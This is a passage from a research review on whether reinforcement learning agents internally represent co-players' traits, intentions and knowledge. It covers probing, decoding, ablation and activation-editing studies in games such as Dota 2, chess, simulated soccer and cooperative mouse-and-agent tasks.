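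Agents played half of their training games against another learning agent and half against scripted players. Each scripted player had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents trained against scripted players learned to find a good response to each within a single game. With this mixture of opponents, the learning agents learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect if the researchers removed the scripted players or told the agents which opponent they faced.

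The proposed explanation is that an agent that adapts to its opponent during a game can be pressured by that opponent. To test this, the researchers froze one adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the way the frozen one adapted, and took a larger share of the reward. When two agents trained this way played each other, they pushed each other towards cooperation.

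One version of these agents learns to predict the whole game, including the opponent's actions, so it unsurprisingly infers what the opponent is like. The other version is closer to the cooking agents because it has a recurrent network of the same size and learns only from reward. It too adapted to the scripted players.

The scripted players in this experiment vary, but they also respond to what the agent did in the previous round, so the agent influences them. The experiment therefore combines variety with influence, as the full cooking agent does, and doesn't show that variety alone is enough. Its evidence comes from how the agents play, so it doesn't establish what their hidden states contain.

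In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an Overcooked agent in many different kitchens. Its partners were saved at early, middle and late stages of their own training, so some were much more skilled than others. The researchers could decode a partner's skill level from the agent's internal activity. The 73 human players who worked with the agent rated it as more adaptable than the agents it was compared with.

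This agent can't assign subtasks, but it is also trained to predict the next state of the game. That state depends partly on what the partner does, so this objective directly rewards information about the partner. The researchers found that the objective and the variety of partners both encouraged the network to represent skill. This is compatible with the weak results for the non-influential cook, because prediction gives the network an incentive to learn about partners that task reward alone might not provide.

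The usefulness of such a partner model depends on what the agent can already see. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) gave each teammate a visible but noisy cue to its goals, such as which fruit it wanted to collect. They tested agents with and without a component built to predict the teammate's actions. The component helped less as the cue revealed more.

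An agent can also use history to infer something more temporary than a trait, such as an opponent's current hand. In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained an agent to play Indian Rummy and fitted a linear probe to predict the opponent's hidden cards. The probe reached an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.710 for simple card counting, which rules out the cards already seen and treats the others as equally likely. The probe's 13 highest-ranked cards included 47.2% of the opponent's hand, compared with 37.3% for card counting.

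The rummy network has no recurrent memory, but it receives the opponent's past discards and the cards the opponent picked up as inputs. Card counting ignores what these suggest about the rest of the hand. A probe on the inputs might do just as well as the probe on the network, but Mohan did not test one, so it is unclear how much the network adds to the information in its inputs.

All these probes measure how accurate an agent's information is at a given time. A stricter test for a trait is whether the estimate changes by the right amount with each new piece of evidence. Sobotka and colleagues ran this test on their language models by comparing each change in the decoded estimate of the opponent's type with the change that Bayes' rule requires. In the repeated games, the correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. At least one model also changed its estimate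 by about the right amount at first but by too little later.

The same test would suit the cooking game, since the researchers set the cooldowns and could calculate how much each of the partner's actions reveals. They would have to apply the probe to individual hidden states, because an average over the episode responds less and less to new evidence, even if the agent tracks that evidence well.

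## What other agents intend to do next

An agent has much less evidence about a co-player's intentions than about its traits, because intentions can change quickly. In a cooking game, a cook's speed can stay the same for hundreds of steps, but its goal may change as soon as someone else takes the last onion. Probes for intentions are also easier to misread, because a probe can score well by detecting the agent's own plan or a general forecast of the game rather than a representation of the co-player's intentions.

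In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Suppose a probe on a defending agent's hidden state predicts that one of its team's towers will fall within a minute. The probe may be detecting the agent's own plan to leave the tower undefended. The hidden state may only reflect that the opponents are far ahead, since teams that are far ahead destroy towers. Or it may encode that these opponents are gathering to attack this tower, which would be a representation of their goal.

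A probe can score fairly well at predicting whether a tower will fall just by detecting who is winning. Suppose the opponents are ahead in 500 of 1,000 test moments, and the tower falls within a minute in 300 of those and in 50 of the others. A probe that predicts a fall whenever the opponents are ahead identifies 300 of the 350 true cases, a *recall* of 86%. Of its predicted falls, 60% are correct, which is its *precision*. Researchers often combine the two into an *F1 score*, their harmonic mean, which is 0.71 here, compared with 0.52 for always predicting a fall. To test for the opponents' goal, a researcher could compare only moments with the same lead, or have the probe predict which of several towers the opponents will attack.

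### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, studied three agents that had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. A linear probe on one agent's first hidden layer predicted which landmark another agent would end up covering. It was right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and did better than a probe on the first agent's observations.

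The agent's own plan could account for the lower end of this range. The agents are supposed to cover different landmarks, so a probe that reads only the agent's own destination can exclude that landmark, pick between the other two, and be right about half the time. The researchers also ran a probe on the agent's actions, which did no better than chance, but this doesn't rule out the explanation. An acceleration to the left doesn't identify a landmark unless the probe also has the landmarks' positions as input.

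The other agents' distances to the landmarks could explain much of the rest. These networks have no memory and receive the other agents' positions but not their velocities, so an agent can't tell which way the others are moving. It can work out which landmark each of them is closest to, which a linear probe can't easily do from raw coordinates. An untrained hidden layer might also make the closest landmark easier for a probe to decode, but Matiisen and colleagues did not test one.

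The standard training method also let agents form habits. One agent covered landmark 3 in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could predict its destination without using any information from the network. The researchers therefore took their main probe results from agents trained with a randomly shuffled order in each episode, which discouraged such habits.

They also paired each agent trained with the standard method with two scripted partners that went straight to fixed landmarks. The agent that preferred landmark 3 completed the team's task in 78% of episodes when that landmark was free, but in only 5% when landmark 1 was free instead. It could see where its partners were but rarely changed its destination in response.

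### The OpenAI Five decoders

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, the system that beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. Five copies of one recurrent network, each with its own hidden state, control the team's five heroes. The copies receive nearly identical observations because teammates in Dota 2 share what they see. Areas far from the team's heroes and buildings stay hidden. The agents trained by self-play, with 80% of games against the current version and 20% against older ones.

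In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained decoders to predict future events from the hidden state. The decoders are small multi-layer networks, so unlike linear probes, they can compute nonlinear functions. Some predict *team objectives*, such as the hero destroying a tower, and others predict *enemy objectives*, in which the opponents destroy one of the team's buildings.

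The label for each moment depends on how soon the event happens:

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the event occurs on the next step and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 1 - 1/900$. The label is 1 just before the event and smaller at each earlier step. At 7.5 steps a second, it is about 0.78 at 30 seconds before the event and 0.47 at 90 seconds before. The training slices were 34 seconds long, too short to contain most of the events that matter. Training therefore used the decoder's own prediction at the end of a slice as an estimate of what happened afterwards, much as a value function is trained on its own later estimates.

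The researchers tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, using thresholds chosen on 4,000 other games. They repeated this for versions of the agent saved during training. Decoding of team objectives peaked at about version 10,000, while decoding of enemy objectives kept improving up to the last version, 56,000.

This might mean that the agents learned to anticipate opponents later than they learned to pursue their own objectives. But opponents also change in self-play, and stronger ones may attack in a more orderly way, which would make their attacks easier to predict from the same information. Raiman and colleagues do not say whether they tested every version on the same games.

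The agent's play kept improving long after the team objectives had stopped becoming easier to decode. The version numbers match those of Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch. Berner and colleagues report that Rerun's skill rating rose from 210 at version 15,000 to 258 at version 54,000, on a scale where an agent rated 8.3 points higher than its opponent wins about 80% of games.

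### What training put into the hidden state

Raiman and colleagues present future plans as something the agents were not explicitly trained to represent, which is correct for towers. Berner and colleagues explain that the decoders for buildings were trained separately, and that their errors were blocked from changing the agent's network. The win-probability decoder had no such block, so its errors did adjust the agent's network, though with a very small weight. Training therefore directly encouraged the hidden state to represent who was winning, which is the same information that makes a tower's fall predictable in the example above.

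The value function probably had a larger effect. It uses the same hidden state as the policy, and it has to estimate future reward, which includes reward for destroying towers. The reward also subtracts whatever the opposing team earns, so an upcoming attack by the opponents lowers the correct estimate. The hidden state may therefore contain forecasts of lost towers even if the policy doesn't use them.

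The forecasts contain more information than which team is winning. In the first game against the world champions, the decoders gave different answers for different heroes on the same team. When they predicted that one or two heroes would miss an attack, those heroes were busy elsewhere on the map. All five heroes share the same score, so the lead can't explain why the predictions differed, though the heroes' positions might.

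At another point in that game, two of OpenAI Five's heroes were attacking a tower, and the decoders' predictions that they would help destroy it rose. Human opponents then chased the heroes away, and the predictions fell to zero. Half a minute later, small computer-controlled units that neither team commands destroyed the tower. The decoders had been tracking what the heroes would do, as their labels required, and not simply whether the tower would fall.

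If these are plans, they are the agent's own or its teammates'. To find opponents' intentions, one would look at the enemy objectives, but most of the published examples from the championship games concern the agents' own attacks.

### Planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead

Raiman and colleagues conclude that OpenAI Five plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. For each objective, they looked for the earliest moment at which a decoder correctly predicted it. These moments came earlier in versions of OpenAI Five with more training. In one game against the champions, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out.

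The earliest correct prediction is a lenient measure. A decoder that ignored the hidden state and predicted the event at random, with a 5% chance each second, would have a 95% chance of predicting it at least once between 90 and 30 seconds beforehand. Real decoders are surely better than this, and the F1 score does penalise false alarms, but a single F1 score doesn't show how many of the false alarms were long-range predictions. Reporting precision and recall separately for predictions made 30, 60 and 90 seconds ahead would be more informative.

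An early forecast can also be correct when the agent has no plan. Berner and colleagues ask whether an agent plans to attack a tower or just does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. An agent without a plan may still end up at the same tower a minute later because it keeps winning fights along the same path. A nonlinear decoder could learn that heroes with a given health and position usually reach the tower. Raiman and colleagues do not report results for a decoder trained on the observations alone.

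Self-play makes the enemy forecasts harder to interpret, because the agent could learn what teams generally do in each situation without inferring anything about the particular team it faced. Games against opponents with unusual habits would help test this. If the decoders' forecasts adjusted to a team that kept ignoring weakly defended towers, the hidden state would have to contain something about that team.

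### A partner's corridor

In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao (2026) uses a small experiment to test directly whether agents represent a partner's goal. Two agents start at the bottom of a nine-by-seven grid and travel through three corridors to goals at the top. Each agent knows only its own goal. They are penalized for colliding, so it helps to work out which corridor the partner will take.

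The agents share a recurrent network whose hidden state has 32 numbers for each square of the grid. Cao fitted a logistic regression at several time steps to predict the partner's corridor, and scored it by *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the three corridors. The score rose from 0.344 at the start, about the same as guessing, to 0.903 by step five.

An agent knows its own goal from the beginning, so if that goal gave away the partner's, the probe should have scored better than chance before anyone moved. It didn't, so the later rise in its score probably comes from the agent watching its partner.

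It is less clear what the agent gains from watching its partner. Five steps are enough to cross much of this grid, so by then the partner may be in front of its corridor or inside it. Its position alone could then reveal its goal, as with the partner at the fork, without any Bayesian inference by the agent. Since the hidden state preserves the layout of the grid, the probe may be decoding only the partner's position. Cao reports no probe on the observations or on an untrained network.

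Cao also tried to change the agent's behaviour. During an episode, Cao scaled the probe's weight vector for one corridor to match the hidden state's magnitude, then added it to the hidden state. If the policy used the direction of this vector to represent the partner's goal, the agent should have acted as if its partner were heading for that corridor. The action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but the agent's longer-term behaviour did not change.

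Of the directions for the three corridors, only the right-hand one shifted the action probabilities more than a random vector did, 1.35 times as much. This is weak evidence of an effect. If Cao used one random vector and all four vectors were equally meaningless, at least one of the three directions would still produce a larger shift than the random vector in three out of four such experiments.

### Why the injection may have failed

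Cao's explanation is geometric. A probe finds the direction that best predicts the partner's goal, but the policy may read other directions. A hidden state of two numbers is enough to show how this could happen. Let $g$ be $1$ if the partner is going right and $-1$ if it is going left, and let $n$ be some unrelated quantity:

$$h_1 = g + n, \qquad h_2 = n$$

The best linear probe computes $h_1 - h_2$, which equals $g$ exactly. Suppose the policy reads $h_1 + h_2 = g + 2n$, so it uses information about the goal, though with a lot of noise. Injecting the probe's direction adds some amount to $h_1$ and subtracts the same amount from $h_2$. Their sum stays the same, so the policy doesn't react.

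The failed injection is therefore equally compatible with a policy that uses the partner's goal and one that ignores it. The injection may also have worked for a moment, until the agent's next observation of its partner corrected the hidden state.

Cao also raises the concern that the partner's goal might be decodable because the agents share parameters, not because the agent infers it from what it observes. An agent can't tell its partner's goal in a particular episode from the shared weights alone, but sharing weights could make the goal easier to infer, because the partner moves exactly as the agent would with that goal. It is unclear whether the probe would work with a partner that moves differently. Cao plans to train the two agents separately, which would start to answer this.

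### The opponent's reply in chess

In chess, how strong a move is often depends on how the opponent will answer it. Researchers have examined this in the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the search program that normally accompanies it. The network receives the board and gives a probability for each legal move. Like the hider in *Visual Hide and Seek*, it has no memory, so a probe can only show what the network has computed from the current board.

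*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solves and a weaker network does not. Each puzzle comes with the best sequence of play: Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's follow-up. A probe predicted the square of the follow-up with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. This result is about Leela's own next move, not the opponent's.

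The researchers also replaced the network's activity at single squares with activity from a slightly altered board. Doing this at the follow-up square in layer 10 made the correct first move less likely, with an effect as large as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The square of the opponent's reply was less important.

Jenner and colleagues suggest two reasons. They kept only puzzles in which even the weaker network gave the reply a probability of at least 50%, so the reply may usually have been obvious. Removing the opponent's best reply from the calculation may also do no harm, because a strong move still looks strong to a player who overlooks the best defence against it. This test could therefore miss a real representation of the reply.

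Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, probed for the opponent's replies. In puzzles where all five moves went to different squares, probes found the squares of both players' moves with high accuracy. Replacing activity at the squares of the opponent's moves again had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. The network therefore contains information about replies but has not been shown to use it. Some of the probes' accuracy on the first reply may come from the board alone, since probes on a random network did notably better on the first two moves than on later ones.

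Oddly, the opponent's second reply was harder to decode than the player's move after it. This could happen if the same winning move works against several replies, because the network then doesn't need to predict the reply to find the move.

A sequence of moves may affect the calculation without deciding the outcome. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers selected the right move but its final output selected another, usually a quieter one. The future moves of the winning line were still decodable and causally important in these puzzles.

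Leela's forecasts of replies are also weak evidence about whether it models an opponent. In these puzzles, the "reply" is the best move available, whoever is playing. Leela would forecast the same reply for a beginner who always captures the nearest piece as for a grandmaster. Training also favoured such forecasts, because the network learned to match the choices of a search program that explores the opponent's possible replies. The forecasts are better described as part of what Leela computes about the position than as predictions of what a particular player intends.

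### What a partner knows

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A good hint depends on what the partner already knows, so researchers often use the game to study how agents reason about each other. But these studies mostly compare scores, which don't show what the agents' hidden states contain.

A probe exists for a related game, Yōkai, in which players try to group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one, and reveals or places a hint card. The others see which cards the player looked at, but not their colours. If a partner looks at two cards and puts them together, the cards are probably the same colour, so an agent that already knows one card's colour can infer the other's.

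In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to predict the cards' colours from agents' hidden states. The probes beat chance when agents played with their training partners and did worse when agents played with partners from separate training runs. The pattern was similar for cards the agent had looked at and cards it had not. Scores were also lower with unfamiliar partners, falling from 7.5 to 1.6 for agents trained with a standard method.

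The researchers take this as a sign that agents' beliefs about the cards are less accessible with unfamiliar partners. However, they fitted the probes only on games with familiar partners, and Gessler and colleagues found in Overcooked that an unfamiliar partner leads an agent into new situations. Some of the drop may therefore come from the probes failing to transfer to those situations.

More importantly, the probe measures what the agent has worked out about the cards, not about its partner's knowledge. The two can differ when one player has seen a card and the other hasn't. The game engine records every look, so a researcher could label each card by whether the partner has seen it and fit a second probe to those labels. Because the agent sees which cards its partner looks at, the second probe would also need to outperform a simple record of those looks. The most informative cards would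 be those whose colour the partner never saw but could have inferred from the agent's moves.

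## Whether agents use what can be decoded

To test whether an agent's policy uses the information a probe decodes, researchers can change what the agent observes, remove part of its internal activity, or write a different value into that activity. They then check whether the agent acts differently.

### Three interventions

Suppose a foraging robot usually goes to whichever of two apples its partner is not heading for. A researcher could change only the partner's position in the robot's observation. If the robot's action probabilities change, its policy depends on where the partner is. This test doesn't require knowing how the network stores information, but it also doesn't reveal what the network computes from the partner's position, because the probabilities would also change if the robot were just steering around its partner as it would around a wall.

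Removing activity is called *ablation*. The researcher sets some units to zero or deletes one direction from the hidden state. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the edited hidden state is

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

If the robot does worse after part of its hidden state is removed, the cause may not be the loss of information about its partner. The same units can carry other information that the robot needs, and the edited hidden state may be unlike any that occurred in training, which can disrupt the network in unrelated ways. Researchers therefore compare the result with the effect of removing a similar amount of activity elsewhere.

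Ablation can also miss information that the policy uses. Suppose two units are both 1 when the partner is heading right and −1 when it is heading left, and the policy acts on the sign of their sum. Setting one unit to zero leaves the sign unchanged, so the robot behaves as before.

*Activation editing* writes in a different value instead. If the researcher reverses both units, the robot should go to the apple that would be right if its partner had the other goal. General damage to the network would rarely produce such a specific mistake, so a positive result is strong evidence that the robot uses the information. Ehrlich and colleagues got a positive result from a test of this kind, although the transformers they studied were trained to predict other agents. A negative result is harder to interpret. Cao's injection may have failed because the policy does not use the partner's goal or because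 it reads that goal from a different direction.

### Moving one player on a soccer pitch

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, introduced a way to measure how much an agent reacts to a change in its input. Their agents play two-a-side soccer in a physics simulation, where they can accelerate, turn and jump. Each agent's observations include the position, velocity and orientation of its teammate and both opponents. The agents trained in a population of 32, with four drawn at random for each match. They received rewards for goals, for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal, but not for passing.

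The measure is *counterfactual policy divergence*, or CPD. For a policy $\pi$ and an object $b$, such as the ball or a teammate, it is

$$\mathrm{CPD}(\pi, b) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \phi(s')) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \phi(s))\big)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is a real state of the game, $s'$ is the same state with only $b$ moved, and $\phi$ turns a state into the agent's observation. The *KL divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

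$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose an agent is equally likely to kick left or right, and moving its teammate to the right raises the chance of a right kick to 90%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. The divergence would be zero if moving the teammate made no difference. For continuous actions, like those of the soccer players, an integral replaces the sum.

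At each step of a game, the researchers replaced one object's position with ten valid alternatives. They did this only for agents with a feedforward policy, because a recurrent policy's hidden state still reflects where the object was before.

The ball affected the policy most throughout training, and its effect peaked early. The effects of the other players stayed flat until about 5 billion steps and then grew, as teammates began to spread out and run less directly at the ball. Between 5 and 20 billion steps, moving the teammate changed the policy more than moving either opponent did.

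The agents' play changed as well. In a test situation, one agent had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it in the centre, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. At 5 billion steps, the agent always tried to dribble past the opponents. It made 0 successful passes in 100 episodes with the teammate on one side and 31 in 100 episodes with the teammate on the other. At 80 billion steps, it made 76 and 56, respectively.

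CPD also depends on how random the policy is. If actions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, shifting the average action by $d$ gives a divergence of $d^2/2\sigma^2$. Halving $\sigma$ quadruples the divergence even if the average action shifts by the same amount. Policies usually become less random during training, which could by itself make the agents seem more responsive to other players. However, this would also raise the divergence for the ball, which had already peaked.

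### Humanoid footballers

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, used CPD again, this time on players with humanlike bodies and 56 joint movements to control. The agents first learned to move by imitating recordings of people, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played two against two for 80 billion steps.

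These agents were recurrent, so the researchers measured CPD only at the first step of a game, from a random hidden state that held no trace of the object's earlier position. The players also start in random places, which makes the situations comparable across stages of training. The measure therefore can't capture anything an agent learns about its co-players during a match.

| Stage of training | Ball's CPD relative to teammate's | Ball's CPD relative to either opponent's |
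|---|---|---|
| After about five hours | 40 times | 700 times |
| After 80 billion steps | Less than 5 times | 10 times |

These ratios exaggerate the differences in behaviour because divergence grows with the square of the shift in the average action. Under the same assumption of normally distributed actions, moving the ball early in training shifted the average action about 6 times as much as moving the teammate and 26 times as much as moving an opponent. By the end of training, these factors had fallen to about 2 and 3. The growth in the opponents' influence is still striking. Changes in the policy's randomness don't explain it, because they affect the divergences for all objects alike.

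The researchers also staged a five-second situation with a passer deep in its own half, a receiver on the left or right wing and two defenders in the centre. A passer that ignored its teammate would kick towards the receiver's side about half the time. The passer did so less than half the time early in training and 60% of the time by the end.

They then examined the agents' value functions, which have a separate part for the reward from scoring. *Pass-value correlation* measures whether this part gives a higher estimate when the ball travels towards the receiver than when it travels away. It is 1 if the estimate is always higher when the ball travels towards the receiver and −1 if it is always lower. The correlation was negative for roughly the first ten hours of training, perhaps because agents that both chase the ball do better when they keep out of each other's way. By the end of training,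 it was between 0.2 and 0.4 for both the passer and the receiver.

The value function had therefore learned that a ball near a teammate is more likely to lead to a goal. This alone doesn't show that the policy uses the same information. The kicks are more direct evidence, but the 60% rate is only modestly above chance.

Liu and colleagues compared linear probes on the footballers' hidden states with linear probes on the last five observations, which also reveal how things are moving. The hidden-state probes were better at detecting whether a teammate was closest to the ball, but worse at detecting whether the teammate had fallen over. The researchers suggest that the second fact may matter less for what the agent does. Training seems to have made the first fact easier to read and the second harder, although neither probe shows what the policy uses.

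### Reacting to a position

An agent can have a high CPD for a teammate that it treats as an object. For example, a football-playing agent that had learned to kick towards whichever wing has a blue shape on it would respond the same way to a blue traffic cone.

Researchers could test whether an agent responds to more than a teammate's position by pairing it in turn with two teammates that start in the same place, one that runs onto passes and one that stands still. After a minute with each, an agent that had learned how they behave would pass to the first and dribble when playing with the second. A feedforward policy couldn't do this because it has no memory.

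In the soccer study, when the critic was recurrent, agents with a recurrent policy, which has memory, seemed to do slightly worse against the evaluation teams than agents with a feedforward one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the recurrent policies may have overfitted to the behaviour of their own population. If so, these policies did use information about their co-players' behaviour, but it was misleading against unfamiliar teams.

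A low CPD doesn't show that an agent ignores a player either, because the measure is an average over steps. If an opponent's position changes the policy by 0.37 in one step out of 50 and has no effect in the others, its CPD is less than 0.01. An agent could therefore respond well to a tackle even though its CPD for opponents is low.

### Shared activity in mice and agents

CPD does not change anything inside the network. In two studies from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), researchers removed part of an agent's internal activity. Both studies also compared artificial agents with mice.

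In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) looked for activity that two interacting individuals share. They recorded prefrontal cortex neurons in pairs of mice that were free to interact, then applied the same analysis to pairs of trained agents.

The agents, a chaser and an explorer, move around a ten-by-ten grid. The explorer earns rewards for visiting new squares, and the chaser also earns them for colliding with the explorer. Each agent receives its own position, plus the other's position when the other is inside a seven-by-seven field of view. Their recurrent networks have 256 units each and share no weights. For comparison, the researchers trained "non-social" agents that received no special reward for collisions and could not see each other.

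To separate shared from individual activity, let $X$ and $Y$ be the recorded activity of the two networks, with one row per time step and one column per unit. The researchers looked for a weighted sum of units in each network such that the two sums rise and fall together as strongly as possible:

$$\max_{w,\,v}\ \mathrm{cov}(Xw,\, Yv)$$

Here $w$ and $v$ have length 1. Each solution is a pair of directions, one in each network, and a standard matrix calculation finds all the pairs in order of strength. The researchers then shifted one network's activity in time thousands of times to estimate how strongly the directions would covary by chance. Pairs that clearly exceeded this level form the *shared subspace*, and the rest of each network's activity forms its *unique subspace*.

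Mice had shared directions when they interacted but not when a divider separated them. Trained social agents had many more than non-social agents.

The researchers then removed the ten strongest shared directions from the chaser's activity before the network computed its next action. Without them, the chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less time and stayed farther away. Removing a similar amount of activity in random directions outside the shared subspace did not significantly reduce any of these social behaviours.

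The chaser therefore relies on something in those ten directions, but it may not be information about the explorer. The two agents are usually close together during a chase, so each network's representation of its own position is correlated with the other's. Some of the shared directions could encode the chaser's own position instead.

Losing information about its own position would also impair the chaser's pursuit, because the network receives grid positions and has to compare the two to work out where the explorer is relative to the chaser. Removing random directions doesn't control for this. A better control would remove the directions that best predict the chaser's own position and, separately, those that best predict the explorer's. It would also help to know whether the edited chaser could still find new squares, since it would probably struggle with that too if it had lost information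 about its own position.

### Common input and matched movement

Researchers who record several human brains at once face a similar problem. According to *What binds us*, a review of synchrony between brains, two people's brain activity can synchronise because they perceive the same thing or make similar movements, even if they don't interact. *An embedded and embodied neuroscience of interpersonal synchrony* calls it a persistent challenge to tell real coupling from such by-products.

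Zhang and colleagues tested both explanations. To test for common input, they gave non-social agents the same view of their partner that social agents had, or a view of the whole arena. These agents had almost no shared directions, so seeing the same scene isn't enough to produce them. The researchers also report that identical actions did not explain the shared directions in social agents.

The mouse experiments tracked 75 features of posture and movement and separated the movements two mice coordinated from those they didn't. Coordinated movements accounted for only 9% of the variation in behaviour. Of the shared neural activity that behaviour could explain, the partner's uncoordinated movements accounted for 20%. A mouse's brain therefore held information about the other mouse's behaviour that its own movements didn't reveal.

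The controls for the agents don't fully rule out matched positions as an explanation. Non-social agents have no reason to follow each other, so letting them see their partner doesn't bring their paths together. A chaser two squares behind an explorer may take a different action while in nearly the same place.

The time shifts also can't show whether the two networks share content or only timing, because shifting a whole recording changes both. In simulations of brain recordings, *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses* found that shuffling the content of what people perceived barely reduced synchrony as long as the timing stayed the same. Similarly, two networks that merely become more active at every near collision could pass the time-shift test without encoding the same facts.

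Another analysis in the study is more useful for judging whether the chaser represents the explorer. The researchers modelled the chaser's activity using both agents' positions and actions, then scrambled the timing of the explorer's behaviour and measured how much worse the model became. This shows how much the explorer's behaviour explains beyond the chaser's own. They applied the analysis to the part of the chaser's activity that directly determines its moves. A linear layer turns the 256 units into four scores, one for each possible move, so only four directions in the hidden state affect the next action.

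In social chasers, these four directions gained information about the explorer during training, and chasers with more of this information collided with the explorer more often. The layer computes the scores from these directions, so the information in them must affect the scores, which avoids the difficulty with Cao's injection. But the four directions contain exactly the same information as the scores, so finding the explorer's behaviour there mostly confirms that the chaser's moves depend on the explorer. It doesn't show whether the network first predicts where the explorer is going.

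It is also unclear whether synchrony itself has any effect. Novembre and Iannetti (2021), in *Hyperscanning Alone Cannot Prove Causality. Multibrain Stimulation Can*, argue that recording several brains can't show whether synchrony helps people interact, and that to show that, researchers have to stimulate the brains together. Deleting shared directions from an agent is also an intervention, but it changes both what the chaser's network can use and how closely the two networks match, so it doesn't test synchrony alone.

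Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest that the chaser doesn't need synchrony. When they paired trained chasers with an agent that moved at random and had no learned activity to synchronise with, social chasers still collided with it more often than non-social chasers did. The shared directions are probably better understood as a tool for finding activity related to the interaction than as a separate cause of the interaction.

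### Waiting for a partner

In the second UCLA study, *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a cooperative task and made a more specific prediction about what ablation would do. They trained pairs of mice to poke their noses into two ports at nearly the same time. A transparent divider separated the mice, and each had its own port. Both received water if they poked within a set time of each other, which the researchers shortened from 3 seconds to 0.75 during training.

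Two mice could succeed without watching each other if they learned to poke at similar intervals. To test for this, the researchers combined sequences of pokes from different trials, which preserves each mouse's rhythm. In 76% of the pairs of mice, the success rate was higher in real trials than in these artificial ones. The success rate also fell when an opaque divider replaced the transparent one.

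In the version for artificial agents, each agent moves around its own side of a barrier. The port appears in a random square on each trial, so an agent can't rely on a fixed route. The agents have to poke within two time steps of each other and then collect their water. They earn 4 points for each success, and lose 0.5 for each mistimed poke and 0.1 for each time step. As in the chase, each agent has its own recurrent network of 256 units.

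When Jiang and colleagues removed the partner's location from the input of agents trained to cooperate, success fell substantially. The same change did not affect agents trained on an earlier version of the task, in which each could earn water alone, but those agents had never needed the information. The cooperative agents might have failed partly because the altered input was unfamiliar. To address this, the researchers also trained agents without the partner's location from the start. These agents learned to drink but not to cooperate, so the task seems to require information about the partner.

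The trained agents waited when they were near their port and their partner was still far away. The researchers looked for units related to this choice. They called units "proceed" units if they were more active when both agents were close to their ports, and "hold" units if they were more active when the agent was close and its partner was far away. Both kinds were more common in cooperative agents. The researchers then removed the units of each kind:

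| Units removed | Total pokes | Successes | Mistimed pokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 73% fewer | Fewer | No increase |
| Hold | Little change | Fewer | More |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The result was the same when the researchers removed more random units, to match how much the activity of the task-related units varied.

The most informative result is that removing the two groups of units causes different errors. An agent without its proceed units rarely pokes, which might just mean that these units help produce the poking action. An agent without its hold units pokes about as often as before but more often at the wrong time. General damage wouldn't easily explain this pattern, which is what we would expect from an agent that no longer takes its partner's distance into account.

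Jaderberg and colleagues did not switch off the teammate unit in their capture-the-flag agents, so Jiang and colleagues' ablations give better evidence that agents use such information. However, Jiang and colleagues' hold and proceed units are less closely tied to a single fact about a co-player than the teammate unit is.

A hold unit may still represent the command "wait" rather than the fact that the partner is far away. The agent waits exactly when the partner is far away, so a unit that controlled waiting would also qualify as a hold unit, and removing it would also cause early pokes. In that case, some other part of the network would have to track the partner. Researchers could check whether the units that track the partner's distance do so even when the agent is far from its own port and has no decision to make.

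Even if hold units represent the partner's distance, distance is only a fact about the partner's physical state. The task doesn't require the agent to work out what its partner knows or intends, as long as partners reliably walk to the port and poke.

The mouse experiments also show how much easier it is to intervene in artificial agents. When the researchers silenced neurons in the mice's anterior cingulate cortex for one second before a poke, the mice succeeded less often, but silencing the neurons after a poke did not affect the next trials. These results show when the region matters, but the method silenced neurons of all kinds. Jiang and colleagues note that they have yet to test whether the activity that represents the partner has a causal role.

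### Writing in a different partner

Neither UCLA study changed values inside an agent's network to see whether its behavior changed. The chase would suit such a test well because, once the explorer leaves the chaser's field of view, only the chaser's hidden state can indicate where the explorer went. A researcher could find two moments when the chaser is in the same square after the same moves, but the explorer has just disappeared to the left in one and to the right in the other. If the researcher swaps the two hidden states and each chaser searches on the wrong side, the policy uses the remembered location.

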